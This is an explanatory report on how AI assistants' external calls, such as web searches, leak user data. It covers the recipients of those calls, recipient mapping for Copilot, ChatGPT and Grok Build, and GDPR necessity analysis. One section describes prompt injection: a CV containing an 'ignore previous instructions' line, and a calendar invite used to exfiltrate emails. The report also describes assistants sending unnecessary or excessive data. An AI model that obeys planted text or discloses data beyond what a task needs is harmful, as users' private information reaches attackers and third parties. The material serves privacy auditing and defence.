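# Privacy and data leakage from unnecessary external calls by AI assistants

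## How an assistant's external calls work and who sees them

An AI assistant is software that uses a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to handle a person's requests. The model itself only produces text. When a task needs information the model lacks, or an action in another system, the assistant sends an external call, which is a request to a service outside the system the user is talking to, such as a web search, a page fetch or a query to a maps or calendar service. Each call gives its recipient some information about the user, and each result adds outside text to the model's input. Both can harm the user's privacy, and the harm is hardest to justify when the call was unnecessary.

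An assistant that never searched would leak less, but it would be wrong more often about anything recent, because a model on its own answers from training text that stops at some date. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) describe such models as static knowledge systems with no access to real-time information. They credit retrieval and tool use with better grounding, meaning that answers rest on documents as well as the model's recall. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, lists current prices, today's weather and the contents of a database as cases for a tool, and summarising, translating and general-knowledge questions as work the model can do from training alone.

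### The call loop

A tool is a function the model can invoke. The developer describes each tool to the model with a name, a short explanation and a schema, which is a formal list of the fields a call may contain. The loop then runs as follows, in the version that OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out:

1. The software sends the model the user's request, the list of tools and whatever context it holds. The context can include the earlier chat, stored memory and the user's files.
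2. The model either answers or picks a tool and writes the arguments, the values that fill the tool's fields. Asked about the weather in Paris, it might pick a weather tool and write "Paris" in the location field.
3. The software runs the tool with those arguments. If the tool belongs to another service, this is the moment when data leaves.
4. The software adds the tool's result to the context and sends everything back to the model.
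5. The model answers, or asks for another call and the loop repeats.

The model only writes a request for an external call, and separate software carries it out or rejects it. Before the call is sent, a deployer can pass it through a mediator, which is software that checks, rewrites or stops calls. Whether the deployer controls this step depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic distinguishes tools that the customer's own code executes from tools that Anthropic executes on its servers, such as web search and web fetch. With web search, one customer request can trigger several searches, and the customer normally receives the list of searches only after they have run. A deployer who wants to inspect queries before they are sent therefore has to run the search tool itself or rely on whatever settings the vendor offers.

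Many assistants connect to their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* explains that users of ChatGPT and Claude usually meet it under names such as "connector". The application the user talks to is the host. For each connected service, it creates a client that communicates with exactly one server, which offers the tools. A server can be a program on the user's own machine or a remote service that another company runs. MCP is widely used; in July 2026, its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

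According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, servers "should not be able to read the whole conversation", which stays with the host. In the July release notes, a sample request to a server contains the protocol version, the tool name ("search"), the arguments (a query for "otters") and the calling application's name and version, but nothing the user typed. However, the design only limits what the protocol sends by default. If the model copies half the conversation into the query field, the server receives it. A server can also ask for more input, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached.

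### What a recipient can see

A recipient is anyone who can read or log a call, whether the tool's operator, one of its suppliers, or a gateway in between. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a call can disclose information. The arguments often state the sensitive fact. The destination can also disclose it, since a lookup in an oncology collection points to cancer even if the query is empty. The third way is through metadata such as the timing, size and order of calls. The table combines the paper's list of observers with the gateway that other researchers add.

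| Observer | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's operator | Arguments, the calling account, time, size, the result it returns | The conversation, calls to other services, the final answer |
| A network operator, such as an internet provider | Destination, timing, size, retries | Arguments and results, which encryption hides |
| A gateway between the assistant and its tools | Every call that passes through it, with arguments if it decrypts the traffic | The conversation, the final answer |
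| Whoever reads the assistant's own run log | The full trace, including calls whose results the assistant threw away | Whatever the deployer chose not to record |

The typical recipient of an external call is "honest but curious", also called "semi-honest". It does the job correctly but keeps a log, which it may later study for its own purposes. Li and Xu (2026) warn in *ToolMinimize* about the log being used for profiling, resale and surveillance. Because the recipient does not break into anything, an audit that looks for intrusions will not detect this.

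*IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could reconstruct a user's request without seeing the conversation, using only what an MCP server holds: the tool's documentation, the arguments and the results. Three other models judged that the reconstruction matched the original request in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on which model did the reconstructing. The experiment gave one server the whole chain of calls for a request, so these figures are probably too high for a search engine that receives only one call out of five.

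Personal traits are harder to recover from an assistant's calls than the request itself. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an assistant on 4,000 tasks for 1,000 synthetic users and asked a model to guess 17 attributes of each user, such as citizenship and religion. Without seeing any calls, the model guessed 17.97% correctly. This rose to 26.25% with all the calls from one task, and to about 24% with only the calls that a single server had received. Most of the information was in the arguments. Tool names and call order alone gave 14.53%, no better than guessing without the calls, and adding the arguments raised this to 27.71%. The model almost never recovered exact identifiers (35 correct out of 16,000). The average gain is modest, and the tasks may contain more clues than real requests because the researchers wrote them from the users' profiles.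 Even so, the results suggest that the arguments are the first thing to fix.

An assistant that runs on the user's own machine can still leak data. Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026) point out in *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* that a local assistant looking up the weather at the user's doctor's office still sends the office's coordinates to a weather company. Running the assistant locally also makes its traffic visible on the user's own network connection. Jeong and colleagues studied locally run research agents, which visit 70 to 140 web domains for a single question. An observer who saw only the domains, their order, the timing and the packet sizes could recover over 73% of the functional and domain content of the user's prompt, by the researchers' own similarity measure. They assumed the user had neither a VPN nor encrypted domain lookups, which is true of many home connections but not of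 every office.

The text of an external call can reach people who were never meant to see it. In 2025 the consultants Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić found what looked like ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a service that shows website owners which searches led to their pages. Packer concluded that ChatGPT had been putting users' prompts into live Google searches, so that Google and the owners of unrelated websites could read them. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said that only a small number of queries had leaked. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed an error but did not directly confirm Packer's explanation. The mechanism is therefore Packer's inference from outside the company, but the finding that website owners could read the text does not depend on that inference.

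### Three faults in one task

In an invented example, a user has connected an assistant to email and web search and asks it to check a severance letter for errors. The assistant opens the letter in the user's mailbox. The employer, Brackwell Foods, offers twelve weeks' pay at £1,800 a week, gives the total as £21,060, and says the payment is below this year's tax-free limit. The total should be £21,600. The model can find that mistake from the letter alone, but the assistant still sends three searches.

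The assistant begins by searching for "Brackwell Foods". Nothing on the company's website helps to check the letter, so this is an **unnecessary call**, meaning that the assistant would have done the task equally well without it. Whether a call is necessary depends on the task, not the tool. The same search would have been reasonable if the user had asked whether the employer was likely to go bankrupt before paying. Real assistants make many unnecessary calls. Jeong and colleagues observed research agents visiting dozens of marginal or redundant domains that did not improve the final report.

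Next it searches for "£21,060 severance Brackwell Foods tax-free limit". The model cannot be sure of this year's limit, so the task needs a search. The search does not need the sum or the employer's name, since "severance pay tax-free limit 2026" would find the same official page. Those two details are **excess data**, meaning personal or confidential data that a call includes but the tool does not need for the task. The legal principle of data minimisation is similar. Li and Xu give a starker example, in which a user asks about the weather near "my oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering". The assistant sends the weather service the cancer centre's name and street address, although the city would be enough.

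Excess data in a call is easy to miss because the schema still accepts the call, the tool returns a good result and the user gets a correct answer. In tests reported in *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026), four current models with no privacy protection completed 96% of their tasks, but often copied optional profile, delivery, insurance or medical details into the calls. A deployer who tested only for task completion would not have detected the excess data.

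While the model is still reading the letter, the software also searches for "unfair dismissal lawyer" with the name of the user's town, so that the results will be ready if the user asks for a lawyer, but the user never does. This is a **speculative call**, one sent before the assistant has decided that it needs the result. Developers build assistants this way to cut waiting time, much as a browser loads a page before anyone clicks on it. Calls sent in parallel are different because the assistant has already decided that it needs them all. Some speculative calls turn out to be useful: if the user had gone on to ask for a lawyer, the search engine would have received the same query a little later. The problem is that the assistant discloses information based on a guess about what the user will need. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a tenant who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early,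 while the assistant looks up eviction law and personal loan rates in the background. The companies that receive those queries now hold a record of money troubles that the tenant never mentioned and may not have.

Each fault needs a different repair. The assistant should drop the employer search, reword the tax search, and hold the lawyer search until the user shows interest in a lawyer. One call can have several faults. The lawyer search went out too early, and if the user would have been content with a general explanation of dismissal law, it also didn't need to include the town.

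All of these repairs have to happen before the assistant sends the call. Software can often undo its own changes, such as by deleting a draft or cancelling a booking, but it cannot undo what someone else has seen. Mohammadi and colleagues state formally that if an observer keeps its records outside the assistant's control, no rule that runs after the assistant has chosen its course can remove a call from those records. Restricting an assistant to "read-only" tools does not help much for the same reason, since a web search changes nothing but still sends the query to the search engine. After the lawyer search is sent, the user can delete the chat and the deployer can clean its own logs, but the search engine's copy remains until the search engine deletes it.

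### Attackers and prompt injection

Some adversaries do more than read their logs. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey by Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), distinguishes the honest but curious party from the malicious one, who actively tries to extract data. An attacker may plant text where the assistant will read it, receive the data the assistant gives away, or both. A defence that works against a curious provider can fail against someone who is steering the assistant. For example, removing excess data from legitimate queries leaves a curious search engine provider with less to study, but it may do little against an attacker who has got the assistant to send the whole letter to an address the attacker chose.

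The usual way to steer an assistant is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in content the assistant reads and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may obey. David C explains that a language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, with no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's sentence, whereas a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this weakness completely, and advises designers to limit what a deceived model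 can do.

A deceived model that can make external calls can exfiltrate private data, which means sending it to someone who should not have it. Privacy International cites a security researcher who used a malicious calendar invitation to make an assistant disclose the user's emails through its connectors to Google Calendar and Gmail. The assistant in the severance case has similar powers, since it can read both a private mailbox and web pages that anyone could have written. Its unnecessary search for Brackwell Foods revealed to a search engine where the user worked, and exposed the model to a page by an unknown author while it had access to the letter.

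## Finding out who receives each call and on what terms

When the assistant in the severance example searched for "Brackwell Foods", the query went to a search engine. An auditor would want to know which search engine, whether another company passed the query along, what contract applies and how long the query stays in logs. Vendors publish many of these answers but spread them across help pages, contracts and notices to administrators. A recipient map collects them in one table, with a row for each route by which data leaves the assistant.

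### Drawing up the map

1. List every tool the assistant can call. Then add the routes that are not tools, such as links the user may click, background uploads, and the model itself if another company runs it.
2. For each route, name the operator and the operator's suppliers. A supplier that handles personal data on a vendor's behalf is a subprocessor, and many vendors publish a list of theirs.
3. Write down what leaves. Look beyond the search words to whatever the software attaches by itself, such as a location or an account number.
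4. Find the contract that applies to this route. Business customers often have a data protection addendum (DPA), which sets out the vendor's duties when it handles their data, but a DPA can exclude individual features.
5. Record how long each recipient keeps the data. If nobody publishes a period, the entry is "unknown".
6. Check whether the user can see the exact query, and whether an administrator can find it later in a log.
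7. Note the default setting, who can change it, and the date of the check.

Retention can differ between models from the same vendor. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) mentions that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping their user data for 30 days to support its safety work. It did so even though several enterprise customers had zero data retention agreements, under which a vendor normally stores nothing. If a customer had written "zero" in the map, that entry would have been wrong as soon as staff switched to those models.

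The table below lists the recipients and terms for web searches by ChatGPT and by Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The entries come from Microsoft's documentation for administrators and two OpenAI help pages, *Searching the web with ChatGPT* and *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT, consumer plans | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
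|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Bing | Outside search providers, sometimes several for one question | Bing, plus specialised providers of weather, sports, finance and similar data |
| What leaves | A few words from the prompt and sometimes from a file | Rewritten queries, which may draw on saved memories; approximate location | Rewritten queries; structured data based on the prompt; approximate location |
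| What the vendor withholds | Username, domain, tenant ID | IP address, account information | User, account, device and session IDs; IP address |
| Terms for the query | Microsoft Services Agreement, Privacy Statement and Product Terms, but not the DPA | The search providers' privacy policies | Microsoft's privacy policy, for Bing |
| Retention by the recipient | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can the user see the exact query? | Yes in Copilot Chat, for 24 hours; no in the Word or PowerPoint pane | OpenAI describes a list of sources, but no display of the query | As for consumer plans |
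| Who decides whether to search | Copilot, unless an administrator or the user turns search off | ChatGPT, or the user by selecting search | ChatGPT or the user, unless an administrator turns search off |

Neither company gives a retention period for the recipient's copy in these documents, so an auditor has to look for one in the search provider's privacy policy or ask. Claude and Gemini need their own columns, filled in from Anthropic's and Google's current terms.

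### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot can read a user's work email, chats and documents. When web information would improve an answer, it writes a query of a few words and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. According to Microsoft, the query does not contain whole files or web pages, and contains the whole prompt only if the prompt is very short, such as "local weather". Microsoft also removes anything from the user's work account, including the tenant ID, which identifies the customer organisation.

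Individual words from a file can still reach Bing when the user types a prompt with a document open in Word or refers to a specific document in the prompt. Microsoft explains on its help page for users that Copilot builds the search query from a few words of the prompt or of any file the user has uploaded.

Removing the account details hides who asked, but names and facts in the query remain. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks what a coworker decided about shipping the firm's product, the fictitious Contoso. Copilot sends Bing the coworker's name followed by "decision about shipping Contoso product". The web has nothing on this, and Copilot answers from the firm's internal data. The call was therefore unnecessary, and it gave Bing an employee's name and the subject of an internal decision. By contrast, when a user asks for a document that a coworker wrote last week, Copilot sends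 no query. Microsoft does not explain why Copilot treats the two requests differently.

A query can also contain a name that the user never typed. If someone asks what public information exists about "my manager", Copilot finds the manager's name in the company's data and searches the web for it. The search needs the name, but a user who checked only the prompt would not know that Copilot had sent it.

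The acquisition example is more reassuring. A user writes that their firm is considering buying Fabrikam and asks for a summary of its finances and strategy. Copilot sends the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", without mentioning the acquisition. In a similar example, the user asks Copilot to summarise an internal strategy document on clean energy and check whether Fabrikam has announced a similar one. The query "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements" reveals the document's main theme, but Copilot doesn't send the document itself. Copilot probably couldn't answer either question from the web while sending much less.

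These are selected examples, though, and Microsoft gives no figure for how often Copilot fails to drop the sensitive part of a prompt. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Web Search*, written for Microsoft, Parekh (2025) puts prompts about mergers and acquisitions in a "needs care" category and advises customers to keep non-public details out of them. Customers would hardly need that advice if the software reliably removed such details.

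A commenter on Parekh's post, from a large healthcare organisation, objected that the essence of a prompt still goes to Bing after Microsoft removes the identifiers. The commenter also pointed out that Microsoft does not claim compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and inferred that the company cannot guarantee that patient data stays out of the queries. That inference is uncertain, since Microsoft may have other reasons for not claiming compliance, but the coworker example supports the commenter's first point.

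The contract also treats Copilot prompts and web queries differently. Microsoft is a data processor for prompts and answers, meaning that it handles them on the customer's behalf, and the DPA applies. For web queries it is a data controller, meaning that it decides why and how to use the data, and the DPA does not apply. In its Product Terms, Microsoft separately promises not to use the queries to improve Bing, train generative foundation models or build advertising profiles, and not to share them with advertisers.

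HIPAA compliance and the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe, do not extend to the queries either. Microsoft explains in a footnote to its page on enterprise data protection that HIPAA compliance is excluded because neither the DPA nor the business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires from suppliers, covers web queries. The documentation included these exclusions in June 2026. The July contract text, Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, more broadly excludes "any use of Bing within a Product" from the DPA. In October, *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (Bertram, 2026) still described Bing as outside the privacy terms that cover an organisation's own content.

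An auditor cannot infer the terms from who owns the recipient. Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum (DPA) does not cover Bing, even though Microsoft owns it. In July 2026 Microsoft made OpenAI, a separate company, a subprocessor so that Copilot could use models that OpenAI operates. The DPA covers those models, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026).

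Administrators should not assume that web queries stay inside the EU Data Boundary just because the models run there. In November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would bring Anthropic's models inside the boundary. Microsoft will turn those models on by default on 9 December unless an administrator has disabled them, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026).

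Developers who build their own assistants on Microsoft's cloud have a similar problem. The DPA does not apply to Grounding with Bing Search, a feature that adds web results to an assistant built in Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft warns that customer data will leave the customer's compliance and geographic boundary, and gives the same warning for Web IQ, another Azure service.

#### Settings and logs

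Copilot can search the web by default, except in the US Government Community Cloud, where search starts switched off, and in organisations that have disabled a broader group of optional online features. The main control is a policy called "Allow web search in Copilot", which the administrator can apply to selected users or groups. Search can be set to on, off, or off only in Work mode. If the coworker question came up in Work mode, the last setting would stop the query to Bing but still allow web searches in Web mode. Where the administrator allows search, users can turn it off for themselves, and Microsoft extended that switch to Copilot Chat in July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

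An administrator can also block web search for particular prompts. In March 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of a filter in Purview, its data protection product, which stops the web search when a prompt contains a listed type of sensitive information, such as a credit card number. Copilot can still answer from internal content. Bertram warns that administrators confuse this filter with an action that blocks the whole prompt, because the two rules differ in only one setting. The filter catches only the types of information it has definitions for, so it would probably stop a card number but miss the coworker's shipping decision.

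Copilot is easier to audit than many assistants because Microsoft logs the exact text of every web query, and administrators can search that log alongside the prompts and answers. An auditor could sample the queries and count how many the web could not have helped with. Users can also see the query under the "Sources" button in Copilot Chat, but they can't see it in Word or PowerPoint, even though having a document open is one of the situations in which words from a file can enter the query.

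### ChatGPT

ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries before it contacts an outside search provider. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells. ChatGPT might first send "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reading the results, "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, so an auditor cannot predict every query from the prompt alone.

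Queries can also contain facts from earlier conversations. If memory is on, ChatGPT may use saved memories that it selects as relevant. If those memories include that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants can become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Adding "vegan" improves the results and most people would not mind it, but the same mechanism could add a medical or religious diet that the user did not mention in the request.

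OpenAI does not give search providers the user's IP address or account information, but it estimates the user's general area from the IP address and may share that area to improve the results. Sharing the device's more precise location is off by default. If a user turns it on, ChatGPT may pass location information to companies that supply business listings or weather reports. For restaurant bookings, which OpenAI offers only on consumer plans, ChatGPT asks for permission before it gives a booking service the user's name and email address. The user can decline and type them in instead.

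On the Enterprise and Edu plans, OpenAI sends Bing what it calls disassociated queries, which are sent on OpenAI's behalf and aren't tied to a user or customer account. Microsoft's privacy policy governs them. Copilot's queries also go to Bing, but Microsoft makes additional promises about them in its Product Terms. An organisation that uses both products may therefore send the same words to the same search engine on different terms. OpenAI may have negotiated similar limits with Microsoft, but its help page mentions only the privacy policy.

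Administrators can turn web search off for a whole workspace or for particular roles. If any of a user's roles has it off, the user cannot search, even when another role allows it. However, the workspace setting does not apply to third-party GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT built by someone outside the workspace. Workspaces on ChatGPT for Healthcare use neither Bing nor the specialised data providers, so an auditor has to record the plan as well as the product.

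Data can also leave in a link. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* describes a user who asks where to buy a car locally. ChatGPT knows that the user lives in London and offers a link to a car search site with "London" in the address. When the user clicks, the site learns the city. The user's browser makes this request, so the assistant's list of tool calls would not show it. The ChatGPT app asks the user to approve certain links before opening them, including every link to a website that has told OpenAI not to catalogue it. An attacker who has planted instructions in a page could get ChatGPT to put more sensitive data in a link's address.

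### ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console

In autumn 2025, users' prompts appeared in Google Search Console, apparently contradicting OpenAI's account that queries are short and rewritten. Website owners began noticing them in September. Search Console normally lists queries of a few words, but these were short texts, some of them very personal. Heise online reports that Packer, who runs the analytics firm Quantable, counted 200 of them. He and his fellow consultant Manić spent weeks trying to reproduce the problem.

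All the entries began with the address of a ChatGPT page on OpenAI's website, which led to a likely explanation. According to TechSpot, the two found a version of ChatGPT's prompt box with a parameter, "hints=search", that made it search the web nearly every time. A bug in the box apparently also put the page's address in front of the query. Google split the address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", and returned websites that ranked well for them. The owners of those websites could then read the full query, including the user's prompt, in Search Console.

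Packer inferred that ChatGPT was searching Google directly because queries sent through a private data connection would not have appeared in Search Console. After OpenAI announced its fix, he suggested that the step that turns a prompt into a few search words had failed and passed on the whole prompt. This would explain why the entries were long and contained personal content, but Packer was not completely certain.

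OpenAI did not say how many queries had leaked. With roughly 700 million weekly users at the time, even a tiny fraction could have been many people. The company also did not say whether ChatGPT was scraping Google (automatically copying search results from the public site). Packer and Manić did not know whether the fix covered every way a prompt could leak or only the one with the faulty address. The people affected had not clicked a "share" button, and they could do little about the leak because they could not delete entries from a stranger's Search Console.

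A recipient map based on ChatGPT's help pages would not have included the owners of unrelated websites. Customers could not have found the leak by watching their own network traffic either, because the searches ran from the vendor's side. The stray address in front of each prompt happened to direct the queries to websites whose owners were likely to notice. When a vendor runs the search, a customer's best check is a log of exact queries, like Copilot's, where a paragraph-long query would stand out from the usual three or four words.

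### Grok Build's repository uploads

Software that runs on the user's own machine is easier to check, because the user can record what it sends. In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab did this with Grok Build, a coding assistant from xAI, also known as SpaceXAI (The Hacker News, 2026). The researcher ran version 0.2.93 on a repository (a project folder and its change history) containing 12 GB of files that the model never read. The assistant exchanged about 192 KB with the model, but it uploaded about 27,800 times as much, 5.10 GiB, through a separate channel to xAI's storage on Google's cloud.

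To find out what the upload contained, cereblab had planted a file with a unique marker and told the assistant not to open it. The researcher then reconstructed the repository from the captured traffic and found the file, word for word, along with the project's full history. A second, unrelated repository gave the same result. A project's history can expose passwords because developers often delete them from the current files but leave them in old versions. In a separate test, the assistant read a file of fake passwords during a task and sent them on without masking them.

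The tests show that the data left the machine and that xAI's storage accepted it. They do not show that anyone at xAI read the code or trained a model on it. The behaviour is also not typical of coding assistants, although all the cloud-based ones send the files they open. In cereblab's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not upload the repository. Google's Gemini tool did not upload it while idle, but it hit a usage limit before the realistic test finished.

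xAI's statements to users did not match the traffic. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*, the company had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. The uploads continued even after cereblab turned off the "Improve the model" setting, because it controlled only whether xAI could train on the data. An auditor who saw that training was off could not conclude from this that the code stayed on the machine.

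The uploads stopped on 13 July, and six further tests found none. The version on cereblab's machine had not changed, so xAI must have switched them off from its own servers. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded before then. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes xAI as saying that it had kept data by default during the early beta for customers without a zero data retention agreement, and that it had respected the choice of users who disabled uploads. This does not necessarily contradict cereblab's result, because xAI may have meant a different setting from the one about training. xAI also published the tool's source code, where Willison found remnants of the upload code, including at least one function that now always returns an error.

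Axios reported that it was still unclear how many users the uploads affected, which versions made them, how long xAI stored the data, whether anyone accessed it, and how customers could verify the deletion. Developers whose repositories contained passwords or access keys had to consider replacing them, since deleting the data could not undo the exposure.

Grok Build also shows that a map drawn from a list of tools can miss external calls. The model did not request the upload, so a mediator placed between the model and its tools would not have detected it. For software on a user's machine, the auditor should plant a marked file that the test task does not need, record all network traffic during the task, and search the traffic for the marker. Comparing the total volume sent with what the task needed is a cruder test, but it would have been enough to detect this upload.

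### Keeping the map current

An accurate record of who receives each call and on what terms can quickly go out of date, and controls can be withdrawn. Until May 2026, Microsoft gave customers at least six months' notice of most new subprocessors. PPC Land reports that an update to Microsoft's data protection addendum that month cut the notice for AI subprocessors to 30 days. Topedia Blog's *Domain Exclusion for Web grounding in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes a feature that let administrators exclude chosen websites from Copilot's web results. According to an update to the post on 12 August, Microsoft had withdrawn the feature for the time being.

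The queries can change while the terms stay the same. In August 2026 Willison reported figures from a company that tracks ChatGPT's searches. For weeks, 0.3–0.5% of the queries had used the "site:" operator, which limits a search to one website. On 8 August the share jumped to 16–17%. The figures cover only the prompts that the company monitors. In its public announcement that week, OpenAI mentioned only more reliable facts and more focused answers.

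A monthly check of the vendor's documents is a reasonable minimum, since supplier notices can be as short as 30 days. The auditor should save a dated copy each time because vendors edit these pages in place. The auditor should also repeat the traffic test for locally installed software on the same schedule, even if the version number hasn't changed, because xAI was able to change what Grok Build sent without an update.

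## Working out what data protection law requires

Once an auditor knows who receives a call, they can ask whether the law allowed the deployer to send it. The main law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). No court seems to have applied it to an assistant's external calls, so the auditor has to reason from rulings on other subjects: train tickets, advertising and a failed Spanish bank. They can start by asking whether the query is personal data, because the later questions arise only if it is.

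The earlier severance search, "£21,060 severance Brackwell Foods tax-free limit", works as a test case. The user lives in Britain, which kept the GDPR's wording on data minimisation after leaving the EU. British courts may consider EU judgments made since 2021 but do not have to follow them.

### Is the query personal data?

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The company that runs the assistant knows which account the severance query came from, so the query is clearly personal data for that company. It is less certain whether the query is personal data for a search engine that receives it without a name, account or IP address.

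The leading case on this point is *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a random code in place of each commenter's name, and kept the identities to itself. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the EU explained in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that such pseudonymised data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the identities, but not for a recipient who cannot work them out.

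Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, draws two conditions for anonymity from the judgment. The recipient must be unable to undo the measures that hide the person's identity. Those measures must also prevent the recipient from identifying the person in other ways, such as by cross-checking against other data it holds. She reads the Court as leaving it to whoever claims the data is anonymous to show that both conditions are met.

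Many search queries would probably fail the second condition. The SRB filtered and grouped the comments before Deloitte saw them, whereas a model writes its queries in free text. Microsoft's example query about a shipping decision contains a coworker's name, so removing the account details does not make it anonymous for Bing. The severance query names nobody, but the search engine may hold other searches about redundancy at Brackwell Foods from a signed-in user in the same town. A customer cannot check this from outside, and should assume that a query with a specific sum, employer or address is personal data for the recipient too, though a general query such as "Severance pay tax-free limit 2026" very likely is not.

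The Court was firmer about the duty to inform people, which depends on whether the data is personal for the controller at collection, regardless of whether it is personal for the recipient. *EDPS v SRB* concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR. A deployer therefore cannot leave search engines out of its privacy notice on the ground that the queries are anonymous when they arrive.

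The notice may describe recipients by category, such as "search providers". If a user later asks who received their data, the controller must normally name the actual companies, as the Court ruled in *Österreichische Post* (2023). A deployer that keeps no record of its calls will struggle to name them.

### Who is responsible for the call?

When a firm gives its staff an assistant, the firm is normally the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and the vendor is its processor. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that binds the vendor to the firm's documented instructions. The vendor also needs the firm's authorisation before it brings in another processor. The GDPR does not cover a private person who uses an assistant for purely household purposes, but it still applies to the company that provides the assistant.

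The model cannot take on any of this responsibility. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes this point in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on AI agents. Deployers do not fully control what an agent does, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. The ICO mentions that an organisation could limit an agent to specific internal information for certain tasks so that it does not call external tools. A deployer that left web search on for every task could not easily blame the model for a search.

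*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, suggests imagining a person in the agent's place. Its example is an employee's business trip. The firm could ask an office assistant, a travel agency or an AI agent to arrange it, and the analysis of purpose, minimisation and legal grounds would be the same. The comparison works well for the severance letter, because a bookkeeper who rang a tax helpline to ask about this year's limit would have no reason to mention the client's employer.

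The deployer needs to determine the legal role of each tool on the recipient map. A translation service that only follows instructions can be a processor. A search engine that decides how to use the queries is a controller, as Microsoft says it is for Copilot's web queries. The deployer then needs a legal ground for giving the search engine the data, and cannot rely on its processor contract with the assistant's vendor to cover what the search engine does. Iglesias notes in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that these roles need specific analysis whenever an agent uses third-party services.

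The deployer may also share responsibility for sending the data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. Connecting an assistant to a search engine looks similar, since the deployer chooses the tool and benefits from it. This is an inference, though, and a deployer could answer that a search engine gets far less from each query than Facebook got from each visitor.

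### Was the call necessary for its purpose?

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Whether a search looks necessary depends heavily on how broadly the deployer describes that purpose. Almost any search looks necessary for "giving the best possible answers", but the search for "Brackwell Foods" does not look necessary for checking one letter for errors.

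The GDPR requires purposes to be specified and explicit, and the ICO warns that organisations might set them too broadly to cover everything an agent could do. Article 25 adds that, by default, a controller may process only the data necessary for "each specific purpose". These provisions don't require a separate purpose for every call, but judging each call against the user's task fits them better than judging it against the product's general aim.

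The Court of Justice of the EU applied the necessity test strictly in *Mousse* (2025). The French rail company SNCF Connect made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online, and the association Mousse complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL rejected the complaint. According to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ tightens standards for the criteria of necessity* (2025), the CNIL reasoned that addressing customers by title was common practice in France. The Court found in *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) that the title was not "objectively indispensable", in particular for personalising commercial messages. The company could have used a neutral greeting.

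SNCF Connect also argued that it needed titles for night trains with carriages reserved for one gender. The Court answered that this could not justify collecting the title of every customer, including those who travelled by day.

*Mousse* suggests that an auditor should test each piece of data in a call separately. Selling a ticket was a legitimate purpose, but it did not justify collecting the customer's title. Similarly, the severance task needs a search for the tax limit, but the search does not need the employer's name. Assistants commonly copy context into their queries, but that does not justify including the name, just as common practice did not justify collecting the title. As with the night trains, a need in some cases does not justify collection in all of them. A request for nearby restaurants needs the user's city, but other searches may not.

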